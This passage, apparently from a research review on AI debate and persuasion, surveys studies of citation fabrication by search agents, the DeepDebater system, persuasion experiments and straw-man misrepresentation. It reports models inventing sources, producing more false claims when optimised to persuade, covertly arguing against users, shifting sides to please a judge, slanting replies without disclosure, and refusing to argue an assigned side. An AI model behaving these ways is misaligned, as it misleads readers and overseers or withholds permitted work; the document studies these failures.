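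| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Debate and expert questions, with web search | Cited page does not support the statement | 20.9% (GPT-5 deep research) | 68.6% (GPT-5 web search) |

Rao and colleagues counted a web address as invented if it did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had never saved a copy, so a real page that had gone offline without being archived would also count. The two deep-research agents they tested invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for ordinary models with search. The agents' higher average comes mostly from Gemini's agent, which supplied nearly three quarters of their addresses. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5%.

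A working link can still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions and checked whether each link in the models' reports worked, led to a page on the right topic, and supported the facts in the sentence citing it. Among the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% were on topic. The share that supported the facts ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4 at 47.7%.

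When Onweller and colleagues let models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and stayed on topic. Onweller and colleagues suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too many pages to combine, which fits what Hirsch and colleagues saw inside research systems.

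The scoring could explain part of the fall. When a link followed several sentences without citations, the software applied it to all of them, though the writer may have meant it to support only the last. The models are also several releases old, so the best current ones may do better.

Expert peer reviewers also miss fabricated citations. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the detection company GPTZero found them in 53 of the 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

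Software can catch many of the broken links. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests web addresses and let them correct their answers. The share of addresses that did not open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. The tool cannot tell whether a page supports the claim, and pages that do not are more common than broken links in these figures.

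### DeepDebater

The most detailed example of a debating system built around sources is American policy debate, a school and college contest in which two teams argue over a government policy. Teams rely on "cards", each with a long quotation from a published source, a full citation, and a "tag" that briefly states what the team says the quotation proves. Many teams post their cards online, and *OpenDebateEvidence* (2024) collected more than 3.5 million of them, on topics from 2014 to 2022.

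*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepDebater, a system built on that collection that can produce both sides of a full policy debate. It works with quotations that people have already selected and referenced rather than searching the web, so it has little opportunity to invent a source.

Teams of agents, all running the same small model (GPT-4.1 mini), each handle a different part of the case. On the affirmative side, one team drafts a plan. Others look for cards showing that a problem exists, that present policy will not solve it, and that the plan would. Others build each claimed advantage as a chain, with a card for every step from the present situation to the final consequence. The negative's agents read the finished case, then prepare objections, rival proposals and cards that attack the affirmative's cards. The system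 then writes all eight speeches, taking account of the whole transcript so far in each one.

Within a team, agents propose an argument and search terms, and a keyword search returns matching cards. The agents often go through hundreds of cards for one argument before choosing the best one and writing a new tag for it. A reviewer agent then criticises the result, and the team tries again until the reviewer approves it or the attempts run out. The reviewer runs on the same model as the writer, so it may well overlook the same mistakes.

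Roush and colleagues asked five debate coaches, each with more than ten years' experience, to rate three advantages written by DeepDebater and three written by people on the same topic. The coaches scored each from 1 to 5 without knowing which were which. The researchers ran the exercise three times.

| Average rating | DeepDebater | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 4.32 | 3.65 |
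| Factual accuracy | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| How faithfully the tag summarises the card | 4.81 | 4.05 |

The system led on all three, but six arguments and five coaches is a very small sample, and Roush and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. The human arguments came from the same collection, so the test compared how well each side selected and summarised evidence that people had already found. The test also compared the system with trained debaters, so its lead over a typical forum comment could be larger, but the test did not measure that.

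In a second test, DeepDebater faced human-written opening speeches in 20 simulated rounds. It won 85% of them with Gemini as judge and 80% with Claude judging the same transcripts. The reported figure for GPT-4.1 is 83%, which is impossible with one verdict per round because 20 verdicts can only give multiples of 5%. Roush and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge may favour a model's style, and the judges did not check the sources.

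In a smaller study with different results, *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025), an OpenAI model made new cards from the same full texts that college debaters had used for 30 of theirs. The two sets scored about the same on credibility, as expected with identical sources. The students' cards scored significantly better on reasoning, and 97% of them explained a cause and its effect, compared with 37% of the model's. The model had a simple prompt and no reviewer, which may explain some of the difference from the coaches' ratings.

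DeepDebater's evidence stops in 2022, so the researchers tell its agents to behave as if it were that year. They warn that the system may pick cards selectively and make misleading claims that have a reference, and that it may not choose the strongest or newest evidence.

The published sample round is about whether the United States, Canada and Mexico should form a union like the European Union. The affirmative cites Senate testimony by Earl Anthony Wayne, a former diplomat, and summarizes it as a warning that cooperation against crime could break down because the three countries lack supranational institutions. But in the quoted passage, Wayne warns that cooperation could suffer if the United States leaves the NAFTA trade agreement, and he recommends renewing that agreement. In its final speech, the affirmative cites Wayne again to show that cooperation is stable.

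### What an opponent adds

Reviewers within a team are trying to improve its case, while an opponent has a reason to check the other side's sources for anything it left out. In the sample round, the affirmative quotes a 1998 paper by Kimberly Prost, a lawyer in Canada's justice department, to show that criminals hide behind national borders. The negative replies that the same paper, in material the affirmative left out, describes treaties and other arrangements for dealing with this problem. But the negative also treats the 1998 paper as a guide to arrangements in 2022.

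An opponent can also overstate a source. The affirmative cites a briefing on crime in the Balkans to support its new institutions, although the quoted passage advises against creating another regional police body, at least at first. The negative uses the same briefing to argue against new institutions, which is closer to the text, but then claims it "confirms" that cooperation without them succeeds against organised crime. The passage says that open borders in the EU led police forces to cooperate more, and it recommends similar steps for the Balkans. It doesn't report whether that cooperation reduced crime. The judge, also a model, accepted the negative's version in its decision.

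There is little evidence that debaters check each other's sources unprompted. DeepDebater assigns agents to attack the other side's evidence cards. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) prompts debaters to identify sources that counter the opponent's claims and warns that they will lose points for misrepresenting evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) also tells debaters to challenge each other, but they argue over a crime story with a fixed set of clues and aren't allowed to bring in anything else. These debates can show that models follow an instruction to challenge evidence, but not how often a model would open an opponent's link without being told to.

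*MAD-Fact* (2025) comes closer. Its agents debate whether a text is accurate, and each can decide whether to search before speaking. But they are evaluating someone else's text, not trying to defeat an opponent's case.

An opponent that can't search has to judge citations from memory. Khurana and colleagues showed seven models true and false claims, with a real citation, a made-up one or none. Every model made more errors on true claims with a made-up citation than on true claims with none. GPT 5.4 mini's error rate rose from about 18% to 37%, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 32% to 47%. On false claims, a made-up citation made three models more accurate and three less accurate. The models, mostly smaller ones, answered single prompts and weren't told to look for weaknesses. But the results suggest that an opponent that can't search could reject a true claim because its reference looks odd, or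 accept a false one because its reference looks good.

Opening the source would settle many of these cases, but not all. When Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tried to download the pages that search systems had listed, about 15% returned an error because they were behind a paywall or no longer available.

### When both debaters miss the same thing

If both debaters use the same search engine and similar queries, they will see many of the same pages. They may still disagree about what those pages mean, as the two sides did over the Balkan briefing, but neither will bring up a study that the search engine ranks too low for them to see. In DeepDebater, both sides draw on one collection, so neither can cite anything published after the collection's cutoff date.

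Debate systems differ in whether debaters work from the same evidence. *Tool-MAD* (2026), a fact-checking system, gives one debater a fixed collection of documents and the other a live web search, so each can bring up pages the other has not seen. MAD-Fact puts everything its agents find into a shared store. Sharing makes it easy to check a source another agent has used but does less to bring in evidence from elsewhere.

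Different search tools do not help if both models make the same factual error and neither searches to check it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

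Choosing two strong models from different companies may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with similar characteristics shared more of their errors, but so did more accurate models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) looked at 46 difficult science questions and found six that all four of its models got wrong. When models from OpenAI and Anthropic chose the same wrong answer, they tended to be highly confident in it. The sample is small, and one of the comparisons was not statistically significant.

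One option in MAD-Fact is for a debater to search only when it is unsure. Shared confidence is a particular problem for such a debater, because it would skip the search on questions where its opponent is likely to make the same mistake.

Assigning sides offers some protection against shared mistakes, because a debater that has to oppose a claim will look for objections even if it would otherwise have accepted it. Multiple-choice tests, which supply a tempting wrong answer, may also exaggerate how often two debaters would make the same mistake in their own words. Assigning sides helps less when both debaters miss a document. If neither model in the speed-limit debate finds the city's own trial, neither will mention it in a rebuttal.

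## Why debaters make false claims, and whether readers notice

Debaters may miss evidence, and they may also make false claims, such as that injuries fell by half when they fell by a tenth. If a debater cites nothing for that claim, an audit of its citations would not catch the error. False claims are more likely because a debater has to defend a side that may be wrong, is instructed or trained to persuade, and can state many facts very quickly.

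Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which one model tries to persuade one person in a text conversation. The person can object, but nobody argues the other side. These experiments are still useful here because researchers fact-checked the models' claims, nearly half a million of them in one case.

### Defending an assigned side

A debater whose side is chosen by coin toss may have to argue the false side of a factual question. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had a model argue for a conspiracy theory with people who were unsure about it, and those people came to believe it more. The researchers then told them that the model had deceived them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims.

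Some models refuse to argue the side they are given. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra to argue for a flat tax even if it meant higher taxes for people on lower incomes. In five of ten trial runs, the model declined and offered a neutral comparison of tax systems. When the researchers changed the wording to say that some of these people "may pay more tax", it argued for the policy every time. Debate organisers might have to soften a motion in the same way, which changes what the debate is about.

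Accuracy can also depend on which side a model is assigned. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts* describes an experiment in which models argued for political candidates under identical instructions to stay factual. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more false statements than those arguing for left-wing ones. Typical errors were crediting economic figures to the wrong government and calling a candidate consistent when they had changed position. In a debate between two copies of one model, the coin toss for sides could therefore determine which debater is less accurate.

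Many motions have no false side, but a debater may still have to argue against the answer it would otherwise give. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes a debater less convincing. The researchers began with 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models answered each question five times, and the researchers treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped any question where rewording changed a model's answer, which left 145.

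The models then debated one another over three rounds, writing simultaneously. They argued both sides of each question, and a weaker model judged. The researchers turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by their wins and losses. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed.

Carro and colleagues asked another model, GPT-5, to compare pairs of arguments that the same debater had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against, without telling it which was which. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the debater's belief as clearer, more relevant, and better supplied with evidence and examples, even though debaters were less successful when they argued that side.

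Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and leads people to tell more elaborate stories, though they doubt this explains models' behavior. The judge's own opinions are another possible cause. When the same question came up in repeated simultaneous debates, the judge chose the same answer 84.5% of the time on average, regardless of which models were debating. Language models tend to share views as well as errors, so a debater arguing for its own belief may also have been arguing for the judge's, and would then have won more often even with weaker arguments.

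GPT-5 rated how well each argument used evidence but did not look up any of it, so an argument rated as having "more evidence" could include invented examples. The experiment also can't show whether debaters make more false claims when they argue against their beliefs, because most of the questions were about what someone ought to do.

Letting debaters choose their sides would not guarantee that they argue for what they believe. When Carro and colleagues gave models a description of a judge who held the opposite view, the models often switched to the judge's side. They rarely switched when they were given no description of the judge.

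### Rewarding persuasion

Carro and colleagues used ordinary models and told them to win. Irving and colleagues (2018) proposed training debaters only on whether they win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied how this sort of training affects accuracy by training models to appeal to simulated customers, voters and social media users. In the election setting, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. This happened even when the models were instructed to stay truthful.

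These percentages are increases over each model's starting level, so a large increase may still mean few false claims. The audiences were also simulated, and real readers might reward different things.

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported three experiments in which 76,977 adults in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect was the difference, in percentage points, between their average rating and that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

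The researchers also used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 factual claims from these conversations. It scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and on a sample of claims, its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted any claim scoring above 50 as accurate, and 81% did. That threshold is lenient, since a claim that scores 55 counts the same as one that scores 100. The check also covered only accuracy, so a true claim with no source passed.

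The average hides a trade-off. Several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

| Change | Persuasive effect (percentage points) | Share of claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A second model picks the most persuasive of several draft replies | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on transcripts of persuasive conversations | No significant change | +4.9 |
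| March 2025 version of GPT-4o in place of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Instruction to use made-up information | No significant change | −2.5 |

The first two rows cover open-weight models, which the researchers could retrain. The third row compares two releases of a commercial product, and OpenAI does not publish everything it changed between them. Newer models were not always more accurate. GPT-4.5 made inaccurate claims about 13 percentage points more often than GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

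The last row helps to explain the trade-off. Telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing, as it should have if false claims were themselves persuasive. Across all the conditions, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they had controlled for the total number of claims. They therefore lean towards seeing falsehoods as a by-product of whatever makes a model persuasive. The instruction to make things up was a weak test, though, because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

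### Stating many facts quickly

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested eight persuasion strategies and found that giving people as much new information as possible worked best. Models told to do this were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values both worked less well. Across the strategies, each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points in the persuasive effect.

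The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information and fewer than ten otherwise. With that instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% without it. If the totals are rounded to 25 and ten, the instruction roughly doubled the number of accurate claims per conversation, from about eight to 16, and more than quadrupled the number of inaccurate ones, from about two to nine.

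David Rand, one of the study's senior researchers, offers an explanation in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Someone who needs a million facts, Rand says, will "run out of good ones" and have to use some that are not so good. In the speed-limit debate, the best evidence might be three or four studies of injuries. A debater that needs 25 facts also has to cover noise, fuel, house prices and shop takings, where its knowledge and the available evidence may be more limited.

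Combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training makes false claims more common. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that this combination would produce 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. That is about seven inaccurate claims, more than the 5.6 claims, accurate or not, in their average conversation.

### A newer model with fewer errors

The models in those experiments date from May 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave GPT-5.6 Terra the same information-based instructions and had it talk with 1,500 UK adults. They then ran nearly the same automatic check. Of the 12,681 claims it found, 95.7% scored above 50, and 70% scored 90 or more. The conversations still shifted people's views, by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among participants who received no notice about the chatbot.

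This result is much better than 81%, but part of the gap comes from differences in the studies' setup. The 81% covers 19 models, some very small by current standards, following eight different strategies. A closer comparison is with the strongest earlier models under the same instructions. GPT-4o scored 62%, while GPT-4.5 scored 56% in one experiment and 72% in another. The same model's score can therefore vary by 16 points between experiments, but the gap between 72% and 95.7% is larger.

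Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also used only 60 issues, chosen because people had been relatively easy to persuade on them in the earlier study. Good evidence may be easier to find for those positions. Even among the 60, the share of accurate claims ranged from 83.5% to 99.3%. The checker searched the web in August 2026, while the earlier check used the web of spring 2025, so the same claim could get a different score. Both checks used the same GPT-4o models, which may miss the subtler mistakes of a newer model.

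Of the 545 claims that did not pass, 284 were borderline, scoring exactly 50. Counting those as accurate would raise the pass rate to 97.9%.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may supply more information with less loss of accuracy. Their model, GPT-5.6 Terra, made about two claims per message, compared with an average of 0.7 in the earlier study. But that average includes strategies that did not call for facts. GPT-4o with the information instructions made more than 25 claims in a conversation, which is probably more than three per message. GPT-5.6 Terra typically made seven claims in a conversation, so it may have had less need for weak claims. The result is good evidence that a current model can argue for a side with few false claims at a moderate pace, but it doesn't show how accurate the model would be at 25 or 40 claims per conversation.

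### Against expert human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well six models and several groups of people could change a stranger's view of a UK policy by text. The people included crowdworkers, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes, but the models still beat them by 4.6 points.

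The researchers then tried to close the gap between the debaters and the model. They gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They also made the model write messages as short as a debater's and wait as long before sending them.

| | Words per message | Delay before reply | Claims per conversation | Persuasive effect compared with coached debaters |
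|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, no limits | 294 | Under 1 second | About 37 | +4.1 points |
| Model, human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | About 12 | No difference |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 seconds | 4 to 5 | |

The figure of four to five claims is inferred from the reported effect of coaching, an increase of about 1.6 claims, or 54%.

The model lost its whole advantage under the limits. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from how much information the model could deliver. They compared 13 groups of conversations, some with people and some with models, and found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Persuasion seems to depend on how many claims a persuader makes, whether or not they are true.

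The gap between 89% and 75% is less decisive than it looks, because there were only 13 groups and a group that makes more claims will usually make more accurate ones too, which makes the two counts hard to separate. Claim counts also don't fully explain persuasiveness. At human length and speed, the model still made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive.

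The model's writing became denser under the limits, going from roughly two claims per 100 words to more than three. Its conversations shrank by more than 80%, from about 1,900 words to 350 (estimated from the average number of turns), while its number of claims fell by about two thirds. A word limit in a debate would therefore leave an opponent with fewer claims to check, but each message could be harder to follow. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it does not show which of them mattered. In a written debate that people read afterwards, a delay before each turn would probably make no difference.

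In this study, some models were more accurate on average than the human groups and others were far less accurate, so an organiser's choice of model could decide whether the models are more accurate than people. The people in the study were also not typical forum users. The crowdworkers come closest, but they had to reply within a live conversation, whereas someone on r/ChangeMyView can spend an hour looking things up.

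### Whether readers notice

After each conversation, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Participants' feeling that they had learned a lot was linked as strongly to inaccurate claims as to accurate ones.

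A single question about the whole conversation is a crude measure, because a participant might have doubted a particular figure without thinking that their partner had lied. If most conversations contained only a few false claims, participants also had little variation to detect. Even so, people who could tell true claims from false ones should have been less persuaded by the false ones, but the researchers found that both kinds were about equally linked to changes of opinion.

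This fits with how little information readers have for spotting a false claim. Suppose a debater says that a 30 km/h speed limit cut injuries by 23% in one city and by 41% in another, and one of the figures is wrong. Both are precise and sound plausible, so a reader who doesn't already know the studies would have to open them to find out which one.

People may be better at noticing false claims when they already know something about the subject. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that persuaders had more success with true answers than with false ones, but only when the listener was already confident in their own answer. Arguing for something false may lead a persuader into contradictions or bad reasoning that such a listener can spot. When participants saw only a hint with no argument, a false answer was as likely to persuade them as a true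 one, so they seem to have needed the argument to tell the difference.

Arguing for the truth helped human persuaders more than it helped models, which could mean that models are better at making a false answer sound right. The models would have given the true answers if asked neutrally, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of truth from the effect of belief, which Carro and colleagues looked for.

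Readers become more critical when they know what a persuader is trying to do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told one group of participants only that they were talking to an AI, which made no meaningful difference to persuasion. They told another group that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and showed them the instructions. That group's attitudes shifted about half as much, by 6.3 points. These participants reported looking for flaws and thinking of counterarguments more often, and 15.5% of them wrote an explicit objection such as "I disagree", compared with 7.1% of those who received no notice.

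Differences in accuracy do not explain the extra suspicion, because the chatbot did not know what participants had been told and its claims were about equally accurate in every group (95% to 96%). The notice may have made participants resist everything the chatbot wrote, including true claims. The study did not test whether they became better at identifying false ones.

### When an opponent is present

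People who read a debate between two models know from the start that each side is trying to win, so they are in a similar position to the participants who saw the chatbot's instructions. The large persuasive effects found when a chatbot hid its aim probably overstate how much one debater could persuade these readers. The comparison is imperfect because those participants also learned that the chatbot had been told to hide its aim, which may have caused some of their distrust.

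The experiments also had an unusually attentive audience. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use as they liked. For some, it covertly argued against their opinion of a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this changed opinions roughly a tenth as much as a single openly persuasive conversation in a survey. Someone who skims an online debate may be more like the chatbot users than the survey participants.

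The figures on accuracy carry over to moderated debates better than the figures on persuasion. An instruction to win by supplying facts is similar whether the target is a person or a judge, so it is likely to push a debater towards weak claims in both cases. But the experiments had no opposing debater to dispute those claims. The participants could object, but most had not researched the issue, and they were answering messages five times as long as an elite debater's.

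An opponent can only help if, among the claims it challenges, it includes the false ones. Suppose the debater for the lower speed limit makes 20 claims in a turn, four of them false, and its opponent has room to answer five. If the opponent picks five at random, it will challenge one false claim on average, and more than a quarter of the time it will miss all four. If it can first search for evidence on all 20, it could expose every false claim. If the turn had only five claims, one of them false, the opponent could answer them all.

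However, the opponent is under the same pressures. It may challenge a true claim because it is damaging, or answer a false figure with another. It also adds claims of its own. If two debaters each made 20 claims with the same error rate, the reader would see eight false claims, and some would go unanswered.

An opponent might also make a debater more careful, since the debater could lose the debate if a false claim is exposed. But none of the research covered here tests this. The persuasion experiments checked facts without an opponent present, and Carro and colleagues used opponents but mostly asked questions that had no facts to check. A direct test would give the same model the same side of the same motions, with and without an opponent, and compare the share of its claims that are false. It would also need to record how many false claims the opponent corrects, because corrections could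 leave readers better informed even if the debater is no more accurate.

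## Straw men: how models misstate the other side

A debater should find it easier to correct a false account of its own argument than a false injury figure, because the argument is already in the transcript, while the true figure has to be found. In the speed-limit debate, the debater against the motion called it absurd to think every driver would obey the new signs. Its opponent had never claimed that, as readers can confirm from the transcript.

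This is a straw man. *Fooling the Victim* (Stevens, 2021) describes an arguer who misrepresents someone's position or argument in a form that is easier to object to, criticises that weaker version, and then acts as though the original had been refuted. The arguer may do this deliberately or through an honest misunderstanding. Taken alone, the criticism may be sound, since it would be absurd to expect every driver to obey. A reader can find the fault only by comparing the criticism with what the opponent wrote.

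### Distorting, selecting and inventing

A debater can misrepresent the other side in several ways, some of which involve no misquotation. The names "weak man" and "hollow man" come from *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a paper on argumentation theory. The examples below show how the debater against the motion might use each form, and two fair alternatives follow them.

| | What the debater does | Speed-limit example |
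|---|---|---|
| Straw man in the narrow sense | Distorts what the opponent said | "My opponent thinks every driver will obey the signs." |
| Weak man | Answers only the weakest argument or the weakest ally, then treats the whole case as beaten | Refutes a claim about fuel savings, ignores the injury studies and declares the case for 30 km/h finished |
| Hollow man | Invents a silly view and assigns it to unnamed people | "Some people won't be happy until nobody can drive at all." |
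| Fair summary | States the argument as the opponent made it | "My opponent expects fewer injuries even if some drivers ignore the signs." |
| Steelman | States the strongest fair version of the argument | "Injuries depend on average speed, so the limit can work even if many drivers ignore it." |

A weak man argument can consist entirely of accurate quotations. A debater could quote word for word the most careless resident who supports the lower limit, and reply to nobody else. *How often do we (philosophy professors) commit the straw man fallacy?* (2008) credits Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin with the point that choosing a weak opponent misrepresents the state of the whole debate. Checking the quotation against its source would not reveal that misrepresentation.

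Answering a weak argument isn't always unfair. The debater could address fuel savings first and then the injury studies. *Don't Feed The Trolls* treats these moves as fallacies when an arguer uses them to end the discussion early and make the other side look unworthy of a hearing. A program that counted every reply to a minor argument as a weak man would therefore overcount weak men.

A steelman can also mislead. *Don't Feed The Trolls* gives the example of Eric Cantor, a senior Republican in the US House of Representatives, who denied in an interview that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. The interviewer correctly objected. A blogger then defended Cantor by arguing that tax rates were much lower by the end of Reagan's time in office. That was easier to defend, but it was not what Cantor had claimed, and it made the interviewer's objection look like a mistake. A moderator that improves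 one debater's careless claim could likewise make an opponent who answered the original claim look mistaken.

### Where each form can enter

A debater's instructions can encourage distortion. In the brief printed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), winning is the primary objective, and debaters must point out flaws in their opponent's arguments and may never concede. Its guidelines include no instruction to describe those arguments fairly, so a debater gains from any distortion the judge misses.

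*When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) uses stricter instructions. Debaters must explicitly quote each point they disagree with and address every major opposing argument, and any argument they drop counts as conceded. Requiring quotes discourages distortion, much as Reddit's quoting tool does, and requiring an answer to every major argument discourages the weak man. Neither rule does much about the hollow man, because the opponent is invented and there is nothing to quote.

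The wording of the motion can also affect how a model treats each side. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) compared models' answers to political questions worded in one side's preferred terms with their answers when the questions used the other side's. Changing the terms alone reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Debaters can't switch sides because theirs are assigned, but a moderator has no assigned side. If its instructions describe the motion as "ending the war on pedestrians", it may describe the opposing case in its critics' terms.

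In a rebuttal, the debater chooses which claims to answer, so it can easily distort a claim or pick a weak one. The moderator's summary can also misstate a side, and an error there does more damage because later speakers and the judge may rely on the summary instead of the original turns. If the moderator writes that one side "argued that drivers will comply" when it did not, the summary introduces a straw man that neither debater made.

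Research on summaries of public opinion gives some idea of how well models represent other people's views. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from most people's in the country. Every model's summaries represented the opinions that participants described as minority views less well than the others. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues that summaries also depend on the order in which the model receives the opinions.

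Summarising two debaters is a much smaller job than summarising a thousand people, and neither debater is in a minority. But a debater may make its best point once and a weaker one in every round. If the moderator gives more weight to repeated points, its summary will contain the weaker one. Researchers could test whether the order of turns also affects the summary by giving the moderator the same two turns in both orders.

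### Arguing a view the model does not share

Developers train models to favour some answers over others, so a model assigned a less favoured view might state it badly. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed an "ideological Turing test" for people, in which someone writes as an opponent would and tries to pass as one to people who hold that view. Because those people judge the writing, the test shows whether the writer can restate their view fairly.

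*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) recruited 600 people in the UK from opposite sides of arguments about veganism, Brexit and COVID-19 vaccines. Each wrote three reasons that their own side might give and three that an opponent might. Other participants rated how far they agreed with each reason, without knowing who had written it. A reason imitating the other side passed if people on that side agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with reasons written by their own side. *Passing the ideological Turing test predicts lower political hostility* (Petrova, 2026) reports that 54% of the imitations passed on vaccines, 64% on Brexit and 71% on veganism.

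These rates are high, given that some of the genuine reasons must also have fallen below their own average. However, before anyone rated the reasons, the researchers put them all in the first person and removed sarcasm, so "they think the vaccine will track them" became "I think the vaccine will track me." In a forum debate, the sarcasm would have stayed in. The writers were also imagining a chat and had no argument to win. The results suggest that many people can describe their opponents fairly, but don't show how often they do so in a heated thread.

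Other studies of people have had conflicting results. In *Both Democrats and Republicans Can Pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Democrats and Republicans wrote 100-word statements as supporters of their own party or the other one, and both groups imitated their opponents convincingly. But Econlib describes an experiment by Dawes, Singer and Lemons (1972) with students who supported or opposed the Vietnam War. Each group rejected more of the statements its opponents had written to represent its views than statements by its own members.

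Developers have adopted the test as a goal for models. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) states that Claude should describe each side's views in ways that the side "would recognize and support". Anthropic instead measured whether models treat opposing sides alike. It gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on US political topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposing perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

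A model can score high by giving both sides equally thin arguments, because the score measures whether it treats them alike. No Republicans or Democrats rated whether the answers sounded like their own views. Using other models as graders gave broadly similar results, but graders from different companies could still share a mistaken idea of what conservatives or progressives believe.

Tests on newer models suggest that a model's own opinion hardly weakens its advocacy. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. To establish each model's own position, they made it choose a side six times per question. Then, in fresh conversations, they asked it for the strongest good-faith argument for each side. Two other models scored the answers from −4 (strongly backing one side) to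 +4 (strongly backing the other). The answers averaged 3.87 out of 4 in favor of the requested side, and the model's own position made almost no difference.

This is good news for assigned debate, but the scores measure how firmly an answer backs a side, and a firm answer can still misrepresent why people hold the view. Carro and colleagues found that debaters lost more often when they argued against their own beliefs. The two results don't conflict, because that study measured success with a judge, not firmness.

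The same six models were less neutral when people wanted help thinking a question through. When the user leaned against the model's own choice, 46% of replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly, compared with 16% when the user leaned towards it. In 85% of the replies that criticised the user's position, the model did not disclose that it had a view. Moderating a debate is closer to helping someone think than to advocacy, because nobody has told the moderator which side to take. Pradhan and colleagues did not test moderators, but their results suggest that organisers should worry more about a slanted summary than about a debater that argues its side weakly.

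### A view with nobody to defend it

Suppose a cyclists' group thinks that new signs are useless unless the city also narrows its streets. The motion covers only the speed limit, so neither debater speaks for the group. If one debater claims that everyone who doubts the signs just wants to drive fast, the other can rebut the claim about its own side, but it may have no information about the cyclists, and its role may not require it to defend them. Stevens quotes the philosopher John Casey's remark that a straw man works especially well "when the victim is not around to respond." On a forum, one of the cyclists could join the thread to reply.

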